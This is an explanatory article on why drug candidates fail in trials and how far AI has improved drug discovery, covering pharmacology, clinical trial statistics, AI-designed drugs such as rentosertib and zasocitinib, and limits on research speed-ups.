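The therapeutic window is the range of doses high enough to help and low enough for patients to tolerate. Suppose the invented drug damages bone marrow at doses above 600 mg. At 600 mg, it reaches 0.15 µM in the tumour and produces 13 per cent of its maximum effect, which is too little to help. The drug has no therapeutic window, even though the cell experiment was accurate and the target may be a good one.

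IC50 alone doesn't determine whether a drug has a therapeutic window. *Gaps and paths forward in cancer pharmacology and translational research* (Hughes, Davenport and colleagues, 2026) notes that most medicinal chemistry textbooks recommend an IC50 below 1 µM. The widely used cancer drug fluorouracil and the antifungal fluconazole have IC50 values far above that, but they are useful because their peak concentrations in patients' blood are also far above 1 µM.

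Drug concentrations also change over time in a patient, whereas laboratories typically expose cancer cells to a constant concentration and measure the effect after 48 or 72 hours. If a drug's concentration in a patient halves every six hours, only a sixteenth remains a day after the dose. Hughes and colleagues also cite a study of many cancer drugs in which the IC50 changed with the time of measurement. Antibiotic researchers already look at how long a drug stays above the concentration that stops bacteria growing, and the review recommends that cancer researchers pay similar attention to time.

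Developers can sometimes widen the gap between a drug's effective and toxic doses by changing where it goes in the body. Liposomal doxorubicin, in use since 1995, encloses the older cancer drug doxorubicin in tiny fatty bubbles. Niazi (2026), in *Nanoparticle Platforms in Cancer Immunotherapy*, describes it as the standard example of packaging that changes a drug's distribution and toxicity but not its target. Packaging can't make up for a weak effect on the disease. Niazi cites success rates for cancer drugs carried by nanoparticles of about 48 per cent in phase 2 and 14 per cent in phase 3, with most failures due to poor efficacy.

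### What a cell culture leaves out

Organs regulate one another, so the body often counteracts a drug. Minoxidil lowers blood pressure by relaxing the arteries. The heart then beats faster and the kidneys retain salt and water, which pushes the pressure back up. Doctors therefore usually prescribe it with two other drugs, one to slow the heart and one to remove the fluid. A test on a strip of artery would show that minoxidil relaxes it, but not how the heart and kidneys respond.

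The body takes weeks to compensate for some drug effects. The diabetes drug empagliflozin makes the kidneys pass sugar into the urine, so patients lose the calories in that sugar. Ferrannini and colleagues calculated in 2015 that patients should have lost about 11 kg over 90 weeks, but the patients lost about 3 kg, probably in large part because they ate more. Organs-on-chips can connect several human tissues, but they would not have revealed a change in appetite.

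A patient's immune response to a treatment can also depend on past infections. In 2006 Manno and colleagues reported a trial in people with haemophilia B, who lack a clotting protein. The team used a harmless virus to carry the missing gene into the liver, an approach that had worked for years in dogs. One patient's clotting protein rose to about 11 per cent of the normal level, then fell back within weeks as signs of liver damage appeared. Immune cells probably attacked the treated liver cells, because many people have caught the natural form of this virus and still have immune cells that recognise it. The laboratory dogs had not caught it. In later trials, doctors used steroids to restrain this reaction, and regulators have since approved gene therapies for the disease.

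Patients often have other diseases and take other drugs. The liver normally converts almost all of a dose of terfenadine, an allergy drug, into a safer active form before it reaches the rest of the body. Some antifungal drugs and antibiotics block the enzyme responsible, so unconverted terfenadine reaches the heart, where it can cause a fatal rhythm disturbance. Its maker withdrew it from the US market in 1998, and patients now take the converted form, fexofenadine, directly.

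### When only some patients respond

The same dose can produce very different concentrations in different people. With regular dosing, the average concentration in the blood is

dose per hour × share reaching the circulation ÷ clearance per hour

so someone who clears a drug half as fast has twice as much of it in the blood. Age, kidney disease and inherited differences in liver enzymes all affect clearance. Inherited differences also affect codeine, which relieves pain mainly after an enzyme turns it into morphine. Some people have no working copy of the enzyme and get little relief, while others make morphine dangerously fast.

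Patients can also differ in whether the drug's target matters to their disease, so a drug that helps some of them can still fail in a trial. Suppose a drug improves a symptom score by 5 points in 20 per cent of patients and does nothing for the rest. The average benefit is 1 point. If scores normally vary between patients with a standard deviation of 10 points, a trial with 200 patients on the drug and 200 on placebo has only about a 17 per cent chance of detecting that benefit.

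A test that identifies likely responders changes this a great deal. The table gives the approximate trial size needed for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the benefit. The imperfect test correctly classifies 80 per cent of responders and 80 per cent of non-responders.

| Patients enrolled | Share who respond | Average benefit | Trial size | People screened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20% | 1 point | 3,100 | 3,100 |
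| Those positive on an imperfect test | 50% | 2.5 points | 500 | 1,600 |
| Those positive on a perfect test | 100% | 5 points | 130 | 630 |

Something similar happened with gefitinib, which blocks the growth receptor EGFR. In a trial of 1,692 people with advanced lung cancer, published in 2005, median survival was 5.6 months on the drug and 5.1 on placebo, a difference that could have been due to chance. By then, other researchers had found that the tumours that shrank on gefitinib usually had a mutation in the EGFR gene. In a trial published in 2009, gefitinib shrank 71 per cent of tumours with such a mutation and 1 per cent of those without, while chemotherapy shrank 47 and 24 per cent respectively.

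After a failed trial, it is hard to identify the patients the drug helped. Patients on placebo also improve, so those who got better on the drug did not necessarily get better because of it. If a drug does nothing and a company checks 20 independent subgroups, the company still has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one "significant" result. The gefitinib finding was convincing because it had a biological explanation and a new trial confirmed it.

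Drugs often fail even in patients chosen for a good biological reason. Hughes and colleagues report that in early trials matching cancer drugs to patients by biomarker, tumours shrank substantially in only about 30 per cent of patients. In the other patients, the drug may not have stayed in the tumour long enough, or the tumour may have had other ways to grow, as in the bowel cancers that resisted vemurafenib.

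### Pfizer's three pillars

Pfizer reviewed 44 of its programmes that reached a phase 2 decision point between 2005 and 2009, as *Pharmacodynamic Biomarkers for Emerging LRRK2 Therapeutics* describes. Most of the failures were due to poor efficacy. According to *Challenges of Psychiatry Drug Development and the Role of Human Pharmacology Models*, the company could not tell in 43 per cent of cases whether it had tested the drug's mechanism adequately.

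Pfizer's answer was to ask for three kinds of evidence, which it called the three pillars of survival:

1. Enough unbound drug reaches the tissue, and it stays there long enough.
2. The drug binds to its target there.
3. The binding changes the biology that the target controls.

Developers can sometimes check whether a drug reaches the right tissue by sampling spinal fluid or the tissue itself, and whether it binds its target with a brain scan that shows how much of the target it occupies. To check whether the drug blocks the target, they need a biomarker that responds when the target is blocked. A drop in amyloid-beta in patients' spinal fluid showed that verubecestat, the failed Alzheimer's drug, had reached its target and blocked it. The evidence for semaglutide is less clear because so little of it reached the spinal fluid.

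A failed trial teaches much less when this evidence is missing. Suppose researchers think a target has a 30 per cent chance of being right, and a trial of a drug that fully blocks a right target would succeed 80 per cent of the time. If the drug did block the target and the trial failed, the chance that the target is right drops to about 8 per cent. If there was only an even chance that the drug blocked it, the same failure lowers the figure only to about 20 per cent. (Both calculations ignore false positives.)

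Iniparib's developers presented it as a drug that blocks PARP, an enzyme that repairs DNA. It failed in a phase 3 breast cancer trial in 2011. Laboratory work then showed that it hardly blocks PARP in cells, so the failure was not evidence against PARP as a target. Drugs that do block PARP were later approved for some breast cancers.

*Application of Pharmacokinetic-Pharmacodynamic Modeling to Inform Translation of In Vitro NaV1.7 Inhibition* notes that programmes with all three pillars were more likely to succeed in phase 2. That comparison is retrospective and comes from one company. Targets with good biomarkers also tend to be better understood, which may explain part of the difference. The pillars also can't show that a target matters to the disease. Evacetrapib, for example, blocked CETP as intended, but patients were no better off.

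### AstraZeneca's five Rs

AstraZeneca reviewed its own failures and drew up a broader checklist, the five Rs. *Recent Progress in European Advanced Therapy Medicinal Products and Beyond* lists them as the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential. The company's success rate, measured from candidate selection to the end of phase 3, rose from 4 per cent in 2005–2010 to 19 per cent in 2012–2016.

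AstraZeneca's improvement is one of the largest any company has reported, but nobody can say which change produced it. Filipova and colleagues note that the company changed how it validated targets, modelled exposure, used biomarkers, selected patients and assessed safety, and introduced human-based tests such as organoids. Smaller gains at every stage would have been enough to produce the overall improvement. If a candidate has to pass four stages, raising the pass rate at each from 45 to 66 per cent raises the overall rate from 4 to 19 per cent.

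Better targets probably don't explain the late-stage part of the gain. AstraZeneca introduced the five Rs checklist around 2011, and drugs usually spend years in trials before they finish phase 3, so the company had already chosen the targets of most drugs that finished by 2016. Choosing patients better or stopping weak projects sooner could have worked faster. Companies also tend to reform after an unusually bad run, so some recovery was likely even without the checklist. A fairer test would have introduced the checklist in some research divisions before others and compared them.

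### Trials in virtual patients

Several companies now simulate a trial before anyone runs it. In one common approach, modellers describe the disease and the drug with equations for processes such as absorption, clearance, binding and tumour growth. A virtual patient is one set of values for these equations, such as slow clearance and a fast-growing tumour. The modellers generate thousands of virtual patients, keep those whose simulated disease resembles that of real patients, and simulate each one on both the drug and the placebo. The model therefore shows directly who responds to the drug, which a real trial usually can't.

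Other companies rely more on data from real patients. The Israeli company QuantHealth uses this data and AI to simulate how individual patients respond, according to the Reuters report *AI companies run virtual human drug trials* (Beasley, 2026). BioinvestGPT, a start-up in Copenhagen, uses DNA sequencing to simulate bodies that meet a trial's entry criteria, then tests a model of the drug in them. Some simulations take a month or less.

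Simulating more virtual patients reduces random error but doesn't correct a wrong assumption about the biology, because every virtual patient shares it. BioinvestGPT predicted that pelacarsen, the Lp(a) drug, would succeed. After the trial failed, BioinvestGPT's co-founder Bragi Lovetrue told Reuters that "we got the mechanism wrong". Lovetrue's explanation was that the model had left out inherited differences in the size of the Lp(a) particle. This explanation came after the failure, so it needs testing on new cases.

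### BioinvestGPT's forecasts

In July 2026, BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several prominent trials before the results were known. By October, five of six had proved correct. A seventh forecast, for the lupus drug litifilimab, appeared in the October report and has since come true.

| Drug | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Del-desiran, for a muscular dystrophy | No significant benefit | Correct |
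| Moderna and Merck's melanoma vaccine | Success | Correct |
| Wainua, for heart disease | Weak benefit | Correct |
| Ziltivekimab, for heart disease | Failure of its first trial | Correct |
| Vaxcyte's pneumococcal vaccine | Success | Correct |
| Pelacarsen, for heart disease | Success | Wrong |
| Litifilimab, for systemic lupus | Failure of both trials | Correct |

The del-desiran forecast went against high expectations. Novartis had acquired the drug in a $12 billion deal, and its chief executive had predicted peak sales of $5 billion a year (Bell, 2026, *Novartis RNA drug falls short in rare muscle disease study*). In a trial of 150 people, the drug did not improve patients' ability to relax their hand muscles, though *Novartis HARBOR Phase III trial misses primary endpoint in DM1* (The Biotech Times, 2026) mentions signs of activity on secondary endpoints.

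The litifilimab result is harder to interpret. BioinvestGPT had called the drug "suboptimal" for the patients in these two trials. Bell reports in *Biogen’s closely watched lupus drug delivers mixed results in late-stage trials* (2026) that the trials enrolled more than 1,100 people. Biogen announced on 3 December that the results tended to favour the drug but missed the main endpoints, and that patients on placebo had done better than in phase 2. The forecast may therefore have been right partly because of the placebo response, which the model did not include. In a third trial, the drug worked well against lupus of the skin.

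Guessing by coin toss would get at least five of six predictions right 11 per cent of the time, and at least six of seven 6 per cent of the time. But a coin toss is a weak comparison, because always predicting failure would have been correct for four of the seven drugs, or five if Wainua's weak benefit counts as a failure. A well-informed analyst who is right 70 per cent of the time would get at least six of seven about one time in three. BioinvestGPT's record is therefore promising but doesn't yet show that simulation adds anything to careful reading of earlier trial results.

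About 50 forecasts would be a reasonable test. An analyst who is right 70 per cent of the time would get 41 or more correct only 4 per cent of the time, while a model that is right 85 per cent of the time would do so about 80 per cent of the time. The company would have to publish every forecast in advance, because it has made predictions for many trials and could otherwise publicise only the successes. It should also give probabilities, so that a wrong forecast made with 55 per cent confidence counts less than one made with 95 per cent. Easy cases would add little to the test. For example, BioinvestGPT also expects Takeda's zasocitinib to fail in phase 2 trials for two bowel diseases, but about 72 per cent of drugs fail in phase 2 anyway.

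Takeda's research chief, Andy Plump, told Reuters that he doesn't think AI is close to making definitive predictions. Diana Gallagher of Biogen argued that few lupus drugs have ever succeeded, so an algorithm trained on past results may be prone to predict failure. The forecast she disputed turned out to be right, but her objection still holds, because a model that predicted failure for every lupus drug would be right most of the time and still be useless for finding one that works.

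Francisco Beca, QuantHealth's chief medical officer, suggests that it may soon be unethical to put patients through a trial that will most likely fail. Most phase 2 trials are already likely to fail, and companies run them because nobody knows which drugs will succeed. Suppose a company uses a simulation that is right 85 per cent of the time to screen 100 drugs before phase 3, of which 55 would succeed. It would stop about 38 of the 45 that would fail, sparing many patients, but it would also stop about 8 that would have worked, and without trials nobody would find out which 8.

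## How drugs discovered with AI have done in trials

Companies built around AI have been testing drug candidates in people since about 2015. As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed with AI, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. One candidate is under review, and a cancer vaccine that relies on AI has succeeded in phase 3.

### What AI did in each case

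"AI-discovered" has no agreed definition. It can mean that software chose the target, designed the molecule, found a new use for an old compound or decided what to put in each patient's treatment. Success at one of these tasks is weak evidence of success at the others.

| Treatment | Disease | What the software did | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | Chose the target and designed the molecule | Phase 3 began in September 2026 |
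| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Helped find a molecule for a known target | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | Improved an antibody against a known target | Two phase 3 trials under way |
| Moderna and Merck's vaccine | Melanoma | Chooses tumour mutations for each patient | Met its phase 3 endpoints in August 2026 |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | Picked out an existing compound | Dropped after phase 2 |
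| VRG50635 | ALS, a fatal nerve disease | Chose the target | Dropped after an early trial |

### The 2024 count

Jayatunga and colleagues, at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), published the best-known count in 2024. They went through the pipelines of more than 100 AI companies and found 75 compounds that had entered human trials. According to *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine*, these included vaccines, existing drugs for which AI had found a new use, and compounds aimed at targets that AI had chosen. Only some had results:

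| Phase | Successes | Success rate | 95% confidence interval | Industry average, 2014–2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% | 47% |
| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% | 28% |

The phase 2 result is compatible with AI making drugs much more likely to succeed, slightly less likely or no different. If the true success rate were the industry's 28 per cent, there would still be about a 30 per cent chance that four or more of ten drugs succeeded. Distinguishing a true rate of 40 per cent from 28 per cent would take around 115 completed programmes.

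It will be a while before enough AI-discovered drugs have completed phase 2 to show whether they succeed more often than the industry average. *LLM in Life Sciences News Tracker* reports 173 AI-discovered programmes in clinical development in early 2026, with about 94 in phase 1, 56 in phase 2 and 15 in phase 3. Even if all 56 phase 2 programmes finished and 40 per cent of them succeeded, the confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 27 to 54 per cent, which still includes the industry average.

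The phase 1 difference is too large to be due to chance, but the comparison may not be fair. An existing drug with a new use has often already passed safety tests in people. Companies stop many phase 1 drugs for commercial reasons, but a small company with only one or two candidates has a strong incentive to continue developing them. Before 2010, more than 75 per cent of the industry's drugs passed phase 1, and 21 out of 24 is consistent with that rate. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that much of the outcome data comes from the companies' own announcements.

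*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* explains the two results by what each phase tests. Phase 1 mostly tests the molecule, and AI seems to be good at producing molecules that behave well in the body. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the target helps patients, and AI has shown no clear advantage there. If that is right, the overall gain is real but limited. According to the economics publication ProMarket, BCG estimated that AI design roughly doubles a drug's chance of reaching the market, from 5–10 to 9–18 per cent. Replacing the industry's phase 1 success rate with 88 per cent gives a similar answer, raising overall success from 6.7 to about 12 per cent. Both calculations assume that the extra drugs that pass phase 1 succeed in later phases as often as the rest. If other companies would have dropped those drugs for good reasons, later success rates will fall and the gain will be smaller.

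### Rentosertib

Rentosertib is the best test so far of whether AI can choose a drug target. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually stiffens the lungs. Insilico Medicine used AI to select a protein called TNIK as the target and then to design rentosertib to block it. A lead investigator says nobody had linked TNIK to fibrosis before.

In the phase 2a trial, 71 patients took one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. The main endpoint was safety, but the trial also measured forced vital capacity, the volume of air a patient can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20.3 mL in the 17 on placebo. The rise is encouraging because current drugs mainly slow the loss of lung capacity.

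But groups this small can't give a precise estimate. The published confidence intervals ran from 11 to 186 mL for the highest dose and from −116 to 76 mL for placebo. This implies a difference between the two groups of about 119 mL, with an interval from roughly zero to 240 mL. The best result among three dosing schedules also tends to overstate the true effect. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, quotes a warning in the trial's published report that AI-discovered drugs had failed in phase 2 about as often as others.

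The phase 3 trial should settle the question. According to AIAIAI.FYI, about 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take the drug or a placebo for a year, with main results expected in October 2029. If half the patients take the placebo, the trial should be able to detect a benefit of about 100 mL, close to what an existing drug, nintedanib, achieves in a year. A clear success would show that software found a useful target that people had missed, but this would be only one of the many targets that Insilico and its competitors have proposed.

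### Zasocitinib and the dispute over its label

Zasocitinib is much closer to approval. It blocks TYK2, a protein that relays inflammatory signals, and treats plaque psoriasis, which causes thick, scaly patches of skin. Nimbus Therapeutics used physics-based simulation and machine learning to assess more than 13,000 compounds and later sold the drug to Takeda.

Takeda tested zasocitinib against placebo and an older pill, apremilast, in two phase 3 trials with 693 and 1,108 patients (Chovatiya, 2026, *Q&A*). The results leave little doubt that the drug works. After 16 weeks, 69 to 71 per cent of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 11 to 13 per cent on placebo.

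A separate trial compared zasocitinib with deucravacitinib, an approved pill that blocks the same protein. Campbell (2026), in *EADV 2026*, reports that zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 36.5 per cent of patients, compared with 13.9 per cent for deucravacitinib, or one extra patient with completely clear skin for every four or five given zasocitinib instead. The FDA is expected to decide in mid-March 2027 whether to approve zasocitinib, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

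If the FDA approves zasocitinib, many people will call it the first approved AI drug. Nimbus's own head of research, Peter Tummino, has said that this is "not the term I would use" for a compound identified in 2020. Critics of the label point out that the software was largely physics-based chemistry and that the target was already known.

Researchers already had good evidence that blocking TYK2 helps people with psoriasis, so Nimbus mainly needed the software to help find a molecule that blocked TYK2 strongly without affecting related proteins. The comparison with deucravacitinib suggests that a better molecule can make a large difference to patients, but it isn't evidence that software can tell researchers which proteins to block.

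Two phase 3 trials of GB-0895, an antibody that binds to TSLP, will provide similar evidence. TSLP is a protein involved in asthma, and an approved antibody already blocks it. Generate Biomedicines used AI to make GB-0895 bind tightly to TSLP and last long enough in the body to be injected once every six months. Each trial is due to enrol 786 people, with main results expected in late 2028 or early 2029.

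### REC-994 and VRG50635

Recursion found REC-994 by screening known compounds for a treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of leaky blood vessels form in the brain. Researchers switched off a gene in cells whose loss causes the disease, then added the compounds and used software to see which ones made the cells look normal again. REC-994 did, and it also helped in mice.

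In phase 2, 62 patients took one of two doses or a placebo for a year. The drug met the main endpoint, safety, and brain scans suggested smaller lesions on the higher dose. Longer follow-up did not confirm this, and Recursion dropped the drug in 2025. *AI in Drug Discovery* gives limited efficacy as the reason. A company spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the decision to shelve several drugs was "data-driven" and a planned result of Recursion's merger with another AI company, Exscientia. Both explanations can be true, since a company with too many projects after a merger will drop the ones with weak results first.

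Verge Genomics used AI to search data from human tissue for proteins that might drive ALS. It chose the enzyme PIKfyve and developed a drug, VRG50635, to block it. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that the drug did not get past an early-stage trial. Starting from human tissue avoids the differences between mice and people, but when samples are taken late in a disease or after death, it is hard to tell what caused the disease from what resulted from it. One failure is weak evidence against the approach, because nearly every drug for ALS has failed.

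Other early AI companies had trouble. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that Exscientia stopped a cancer drug after a competitor's data suggested that drugs of this kind had limited effect. BenevolentAI cut 30 per cent of its staff after its lead drug failed, and Fortune reports that it left the Amsterdam stock exchange in 2025.

The best late-stage results came from aiming at a known target. Most drugs for which software chose the target or the use have failed or are still in trials. These are only a few prominent cases, and drugs found without AI would probably show the same pattern.

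### A vaccine made for each patient

Moderna and Merck use AI to tailor their treatment, intismeran autogene, to each patient. After doctors remove a melanoma, a laboratory sequences its DNA and compares it with DNA from the patient's healthy cells. An algorithm predicts which of the tumour's mutations the immune system is most likely to recognise. Moderna then makes an mRNA vaccine that carries instructions for up to 34 of them, and the patient receives it with Merck's cancer drug Keytruda, which helps immune cells attack cancer cells.

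In a phase 2 trial of 157 patients who had had their melanoma surgically removed, adding the vaccine to Keytruda lowered the risk of recurrence or death by 44 per cent, although the confidence interval narrowly included the possibility of no effect. The phase 3 trial, INTerpath-001, enrolled about 1,100 patients. In August 2026 the companies announced that it had met its endpoints of survival without recurrence and survival without spread to distant parts of the body.

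Primack and Rychlewski (2026), in *AI is not yet driving drug development*, call this perhaps the most notable late-stage use of AI, but see it as decision-making for individual patients rather than drug development as a whole. That undersells it a little, since each patient gets a vaccine that did not exist before. The trial shows that the vaccine helps, but not how much the algorithm contributed, because the comparison group took Keytruda without a vaccine. To find that out, researchers would have to compare the vaccine with one whose mutations they had chosen by a simpler rule.

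### Finding a molecule that binds and finding a medicine

Much of the AI work in drug discovery involves finding ligands, molecules that bind to a target. A laboratory can test binding in about a day and get a fairly clear result, so software has large datasets to learn from.

A medicine also has to reach the right tissue at a dose patients can tolerate, and its target has to matter to their disease. It must be possible to manufacture in bulk and remain stable in storage. Bender and colleagues stress in a 2026 article on the state of AI in drug discovery that a search for ligands considers only some of these requirements.

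Suppose a molecule that binds still has to meet six other requirements and has a 60 per cent chance of meeting each. About 5 per cent of binding molecules will meet all six (0.6⁶). Software that finds ten times as many binding molecules gives chemists more starting points, but each still has only about a 5 per cent chance of meeting all six requirements.

Software can learn to predict the other properties too, but the data are less reliable. Bender and colleagues describe a program that looked for features that distinguish bitter compounds from others and picked out parts of sugar rings. Many of the bitter compounds were natural products, which often contain sugars, so the program had partly learned where the compounds came from. A chemist will notice that mistake, but similar ones in data on toxicity or absorption are harder to see.

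### Where an improvement saves the most money

Bender and colleagues also modelled how much a company would save by improving the speed, cost or failure rate of each stage of development by 20 per cent. The largest savings came from lowering the failure rate in phase 2, but AI work is concentrated much earlier. Shaywitz, a co-author, compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight, because companies work where the data are good.

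As a simplified example of why phase 2 matters so much, suppose it costs $100 million to bring a candidate to phase 1, then $15 million for phase 1, $40 million for phase 2 and $150 million for phase 3. At the industry's current pass rates, a company needs about 15 candidates for each approval.

| Change | Cost per approved drug | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.31 billion | |
| Work before phase 1 costs 20% less | $2.01 billion | 13% |
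| 20% fewer failures in phase 1 | $1.99 billion | 14% |
| 20% fewer failures in phase 2 | $1.62 billion | 30% |
| 20% fewer failures in phase 3 | $1.98 billion | 14% |

When more drugs pass phase 2, the company needs fewer candidates for each approval, so it also saves what it would have spent on the extra candidates before phase 2. An earlier version of the model gave similar results. Szalay, writing for the OECD, reports that lowering the failure rate by a fifth at every step would halve the cost of a project. In the example here, lowering it by a fifth in all three trial phases saves 47 per cent.

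Phase 2 has an advantage in this comparison partly because its failure rate is the highest. Cutting that rate by a fifth raises the pass rate by 14 percentage points, compared with 9 in phase 3. Some 20 per cent improvements are also surely harder to achieve than others, which the model doesn't account for. If AI cut the cost of work before phase 1 by 90 per cent, the cost per approved drug would fall to about $0.95 billion, a bigger saving than any in the table. That would help companies greatly even if drugs failed as often as before, but patients would benefit only if the savings led to more or better drugs.

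### What AlphaFold changed

In July 2021, AlphaFold gave researchers predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins, which makes it possible to measure what happens when AI suddenly removes one obstacle. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) examines how researchers used the structures.

Hill and Stein used a curated database of about 570,000 proteins, only 8 per cent of which had a structure from laboratory experiments before AlphaFold. AlphaFold's predictions added little for those proteins, so Hill and Stein used them as a comparison group and checked whether research on the other proteins grew faster. For example, if papers on the comparison group rose by 10 per cent and papers on the others by 32 per cent, the relative increase would be 20 per cent (1.32 ÷ 1.10).

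Basic research on the previously unsolved proteins rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to the comparison group. Laboratories kept solving structures by experiment at almost the same rate as before, often starting from AlphaFold's predictions. But Hill and Stein found no relative increase in early drug research on the unsolved proteins in the three years after the release. They measured this by counting published experiments that test whether small molecules act on a protein.

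This suggests that the missing protein structures limited basic research more than drug development. Before a company looks for a drug against an obscure protein, it wants to know what the protein does and whether changing it would help patients. The new basic research may eventually answer those questions.

The study could also have missed some effects because the drug results are noisy, three years is a short time, and companies leave many of their experiments unpublished. Its design can't detect gains on proteins whose structures were already known, which include many of the most popular drug targets.

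Innovation Growth Lab (2025) found more positive signs. Papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles, and work building on it was about 23 to 34 per cent more likely to be cited in a patent. The two studies measured different things, so both may be right. A paper can use AlphaFold to study a well-known target, which would add to the citations but not to the research on unsolved proteins. Good laboratories may also have adopted AlphaFold sooner, and they would have received some of the extra citations without it.

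Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reported that Isomorphic Labs, the drug company that grew out of AlphaFold's developer, had not begun any human trials by December 2026, although it had raised $5 billion the month before.

### Will cheap candidates crowd the trials?

The biotech investor Bruce Booth, who describes himself as a believer in AI, argued in October 2026 that AI will make the industry less productive for the next three to five years before it helps. *The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) sets out his reasoning. AI lets small teams design molecules that once took a large company, but the models work best on targets that researchers already understand, so many teams end up with candidates for the same few targets. Booth counts more than 100 programmes worldwide against each of the eight most popular targets. These programmes compete for safety laboratories, manufacturing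 capacity and trial patients, and most of the drugs will be no better than existing treatments.

Booth compares this with the sequencing of the human genome. In 2001 the bank Lehman Brothers and the consultancy McKinsey warned in a report that the genome would flood the industry with unproven targets and raise failure rates, and productivity did keep falling. The comparison is imperfect because Booth expects too many drugs for proven targets, and those drugs should fail less often on efficacy. But if 100 companies pursue a target and the market has room for five drugs, 95 companies will lose money even if every drug works.

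That is bad for investors, but it may be good for patients, as Booth accepts. Zasocitinib, for example, was a later drug for a known target, and it cleared the skin of more than twice as many patients as the first drug for that target. Competition also tends to lower prices.

Century of Bio's *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, by an early-stage biotech investor, agrees that the rising cost of trials is the main reason for falling productivity, but argues that AI will still help make more and better medicines. Pecci (2026), in *Formation Bio taps Biogen, Pfizer alum to tackle R&D's 'boring middle'*, reports that Michael Ehlers, formerly of Biogen and Pfizer, is betting that AI can ease the work of clinical development. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz takes a similar view in *Uneven Frontiers*, which also notes that discovery was becoming more efficient well before AI. The investor, Ehlers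 and Andreessen Horowitz all run or invest in companies that would gain if they are right.

Cheap design need not lead to crowding, because a company can make 100 molecules and start trials only with the one that does best in preclinical tests. The number of drugs in development across the industry also fell in 2026, for the first time in 30 years, so the totals don't yet show a flood. But crowding could still occur around a few popular targets, where Booth expects it, even as the total falls.

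## How much faster research gets when only some steps speed up

Faster molecule design shortens the first part of drug development but not the trials. How much time this saves overall depends on how long the first part used to take.

### Amdahl's law

If AI does some of the work *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

new total time = (time for the work that speeds up ÷ *s*) + time for the rest

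The computer scientist Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers with several processors in 1967, and it became known as Amdahl's law. Suppose a drug takes 12 years, with four before trials and eight in trials and regulatory review. If AI makes the work before trials 100 times faster, those four years shrink to about two weeks, but the drug still takes just over eight years, which is only about 1.5 times as fast. Even instant preclinical work would save only another two weeks.

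The table gives the total time in years for different combinations:

| Speed of work before trials | Trials and review take 8 years | 6 years | 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 12 | 10 | 8 |
| 2 times faster | 10 | 8 | 6 |
| 10 times faster | 8.4 | 6.4 | 4.4 |
| 100 times faster | 8.04 | 6.04 | 4.04 |

Making preclinical work ten times faster saves 3.6 years, and making it a hundred times faster saves only about four months more. Halving the time for trials and review saves as much time as eliminating preclinical work.

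Only part of the eight years is non-compressible time, meaning time fixed by biology. The eight years also include waits for patients and regulators, which better organisation could shorten. The formula also assumes that the steps stay the same. If a computer model could replace a six-month animal study, it would save those six months without speeding up the biology.

### A project cut from 36 months to 3.6

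Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues applied this formula to laboratory research in *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025). They divided a project into nine tasks, from reading the literature to publishing a paper. Eight of the tasks are mental, and one, carrying out the experiments, is physical.

They then searched the literature for reported speed-ups and found 20 in 16 publications. Most were either below 3-fold or above 10-fold for physical work and 50-fold for mental work. Based on these, they chose a 2-fold speed-up for current AI on both kinds of work. For a future AI that needs little supervision, they chose 100-fold for mental work and 25-fold for physical work.

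The large speed-ups reported are mostly for single tasks under good conditions. One AI system wrote Wikipedia-style articles in 8 minutes, while human editors report taking 10 to 40 hours. In a protein engineering project, an automated system took 6 months to do work that normally takes 6 to 12. Its developers estimate that it would be 15 to 50 times faster than usual if it ran continuously. A commercial laboratory that scientists use remotely claimed that it produced data 90 times faster but only halved the time to publication.

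Hebenstreit and colleagues' example is a 36-month project with 24 months of mental work and 12 of physical work, three of them non-compressible. With the future factors, it takes

24 ÷ 100 + 9 ÷ 25 + 3 = 3.6 months

That is ten times as fast, and the three fixed months now make up 83 per cent of the project's length. With the twofold speed-ups of current AI, the project takes 19.5 months.

The result depends much more on the three fixed months than on the speed-up factors:

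| Change to the example | Project length | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 months | 10-fold |
| Mental work 1,000 times faster instead of 100 | 3.4 months | 11-fold |
| Both factors only a fifth as large | 6.0 months | 6-fold |
| 1 fixed month instead of 3 | 1.7 months | 21-fold |
| 6 fixed months | 6.5 months | 5.6-fold |
| 9 fixed months | 9.4 months | 3.8-fold |

The literature review supports the speed-up factors to some extent, but the three months are an assumption. Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that work on whole animals would speed up less because more of its time is fixed. So the tenfold figure is best read as an illustration for laboratory projects with little waiting, and it doesn't cover clinical trials.

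They also asked eight senior biomedical researchers to judge the future speed-up factors against projects they had led, which had taken six years on average. All seven who rated experiment design thought its factor was too high, and seven of eight thought the same of the factors for carrying out experiments and generating hypotheses. The researchers found large speed-ups more plausible for ethics approval and writing papers. All eight thought the scientific community's ability to absorb new tools would limit progress at least moderately.

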